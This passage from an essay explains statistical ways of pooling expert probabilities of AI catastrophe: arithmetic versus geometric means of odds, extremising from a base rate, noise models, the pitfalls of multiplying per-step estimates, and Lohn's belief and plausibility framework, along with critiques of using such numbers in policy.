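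Experts' recorded models can help in choosing how to combine their estimates. The geometric mean of odds is sensible for experts who share a model but disagree about its numbers. If two groups have incompatible models, the arithmetic mean fits better, weighted by how likely each model is to be right. For the medians of the two groups in the 2023 project, equal weights give 10% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean is probably more appropriate because the groups had quite different views of how the world changes, but giving each view an equal chance of being right is a guess.

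### Extremising

When people have separate pieces of evidence, their combined estimate should often be more confident than any of their individual ones. Extremising is a way of allowing for this. In its usual form, organisers raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than one:

*O*\* = *O*^*a*

In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for moving averaged probabilities further from 50%. Random errors push the average towards 50%, because someone whose estimate should be close to 0% has much more room to err upwards than downwards. Forecasters also tend to be cautious because they know that other people have information they lack, and that caution is no longer fully justified once the estimates are combined.

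The formula always lowers a small probability. A pooled estimate of 3% has odds of 0.031. Raising these to the power 1.5 gives 0.0054, or a probability of 0.54%. The formula's starting point is 50%, so an estimate of 3% counts as evidence that the event won't happen.

For a rare event, 3% may mean the opposite. If everyone started from a base rate of 1%, an estimate of 3% means they have found evidence of danger. Organisers can extremise away from the base rate instead, using

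*O*\* = *B* × (*O*/*B*)^*a*

where *B* is the odds of the base rate. With a base rate of 1% and the same power of 1.5, the 3% becomes 5.1%.

Suppose three people start from 1% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. They each estimate about 2%, but anyone who had all three pieces would estimate 7.5%. Extremising from the base rate with a power of 3 gives the same 7.5%, but extremising from 50% with that power gives 0.0008%, which is too low by a factor of more than 9,000.

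Nobody knows the right base rate for AI catastrophe, so extremising could move an estimate in either direction. Extremising may not be justified at all, because many of the people in these studies have read the same essays and heard the same arguments. If the recorded models show that experts thought of different routes to catastrophe, showing everyone the full list and asking again would be better than choosing an extremising exponent.

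### Bias, information and noise

In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues published a statistical model that separates three reasons why people's estimates differ, which are bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information reflects how much a forecaster knows, and is the part of their judgment that varies with what actually happens. Noise is the part that varies without any connection to the outcome.

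In a tournament on forecasting world events, sponsored by the US intelligence community, training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all improved accuracy. Less noise was an important part of each improvement. People can therefore become better forecasters without learning anything new about the subject.

The right correction depends on why experts with detailed models give different estimates. Organisers should lower these estimates if they are biased upwards, give them more weight if the experts have more information, and give them less weight if the detail mostly adds noise. When several people have separate information, extremising the combined estimate (moving it closer to 0 or 1) may help, but averaging is enough if their estimates differ only through noise.

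Researchers need many forecasts with known outcomes to tell these causes apart. Without a record of AI catastrophes and near misses, they can't distinguish an expert who is biased towards high estimates from one who correctly sees a danger that others miss. They can at least measure some of the noise by asking the same people again later. Carlsmith's shifts between 1% and 10% span 2.4 in log-odds. If other experts vary as much, a difference of that size between two people who each answered once may mean very little.

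### Uncertainty about each step

Pooling is harder when experts estimate separate steps instead of the total risk. An essay entered in a 2022 contest on AI risk argues that people overestimate the danger because they ignore how uncertain each step is. The author asked 42 people, mostly readers of online forums about AI risk and related subjects, to estimate a version of Carlsmith's steps. Multiplying the typical answers for each step gave a risk of about 19%.

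The author then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Results were often this low because one low answer can make the whole product small, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. The author borrowed the method from research on why we see no signs of alien civilisations, which found that the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance that there are none.

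The most important objection from commenters is that someone who has to act on a probability needs the average over the possibilities, not a typical value. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall chance of disaster is 25%. About 7.6% of the random combinations had a risk above 35%. If we treat the combinations as possible worlds, those alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all the combinations was 9.65%.

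Mixing different people's answers also loses the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose one person gives each of six steps 20% and another gives each step 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. Choosing a person at random for each step gives an average of only 3.6%, because most combinations include several low answers. This method ignores that the two people probably disagree about something that affects every step.

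Mixing different people's answers also lowers the estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers. Nine of them answered all six questions, not counting Soares, whose total came from a shorter version of the argument. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers together gives an average of 11%, but mixing the reviewers' answers at random before multiplying gives an average of 5.6%. In the contest author's survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the mean from 9.65% to about 17%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. The low result also depended on a few very low answers. When the author removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

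These objections undermine the 1.6% estimate more than the author's other conclusion, that the range of possible risks matters as well as the average. A pooled estimate of 10% could mean either that the danger is moderate whatever happens, or that it is probably tiny but possibly enormous. In the second case, it is worth spending a lot to find out whether the danger is tiny or enormous before choosing expensive protections.

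### Whether to give a single number

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and would keep these probabilities out of public policy. In 2026 they reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and wrote in a new preface that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to governments relying on estimates based on neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory. By contrast, scientists can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and past observations. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, the expert panel discussed earlier.

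Part of their argument is that, in a democracy, a government that restricts what people can do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. If it bans the open release of AI models, the companies and researchers who lose out can ask why, and "experts said 10%" isn't an answer unless the experts can justify the 10%. Pooling estimates doesn't help, because an average of unexplained numbers is no easier to explain.

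Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks a single probability is a problem because it mixes up randomness and ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one of the six sides has a star. The evidence therefore supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you estimate a probability from the sides you have seen, you get 1/3.

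Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the matching probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert who says 25% might therefore mean any combination in which *N* is three times *C*.

| *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
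|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert has enough evidence to be fairly confident that there will be no catastrophe, while the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn also shows that the worried group and the sceptics could have had the same Belief in catastrophe at the start of the 2023 project and disagreed only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe was. The project didn't ask about this, so we can't tell whether they did.

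These numbers also have to be pooled, and different pooling rules can give very different answers. Lohn considers two experts who put catastrophe at 15% and 20% and assign nothing to ignorance. Dempster's rule, which shares out any conflict between them in proportion to what they agree on, gives a combined figure of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts instead assign their remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

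Dempster's rule gives 4.2% because, like ordinary extremising, it assumes that the two experts have independent evidence. With no ignorance, it also starts from 50%, so both estimates, being below 50%, count as evidence against catastrophe. If the experts had started from 1%, the same two estimates would combine to 81%. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is close to an average and extends the geometric mean of odds to allow for ignorance.

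Lohn admits that the different rules can produce strange results, and that experts' Beliefs may be no more accurate than their probabilities. Experts have also had more practice with probabilities. Converting the three numbers into a probability takes a further assumption. Lohn's formula ignores the unseen sides of the die, but someone who thought each of them equally likely to be starred or blank would put the chance of a star at 5/12, not 1/3. Still, Lohn's practical advice is to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

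A common reply to critics of these probabilities is that decisions about the risk imply them anyway. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On average, the measure saves more than it costs if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states a probability.

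A decision like this depends only on whether the combined estimate exceeds a threshold, so the choice of pooling rule sometimes doesn't matter. All three rules put the reviewers' combined estimate well above the 0.1% threshold. If the measure cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 5%. The arithmetic mean would exceed that, but the median and the geometric mean of odds would not, so the government would have to justify its choice of rule.

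*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners avoid this problem by preparing for several plausible futures, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This works well for cheap preparations and for measures that are useful in most futures. But when preparations compete for the same money, planners have to judge which dangers are more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still object to the $50 billion measure, because calculating that it is worth the cost if the risk is above 5% gives the public no reason to believe that the risk is that high.
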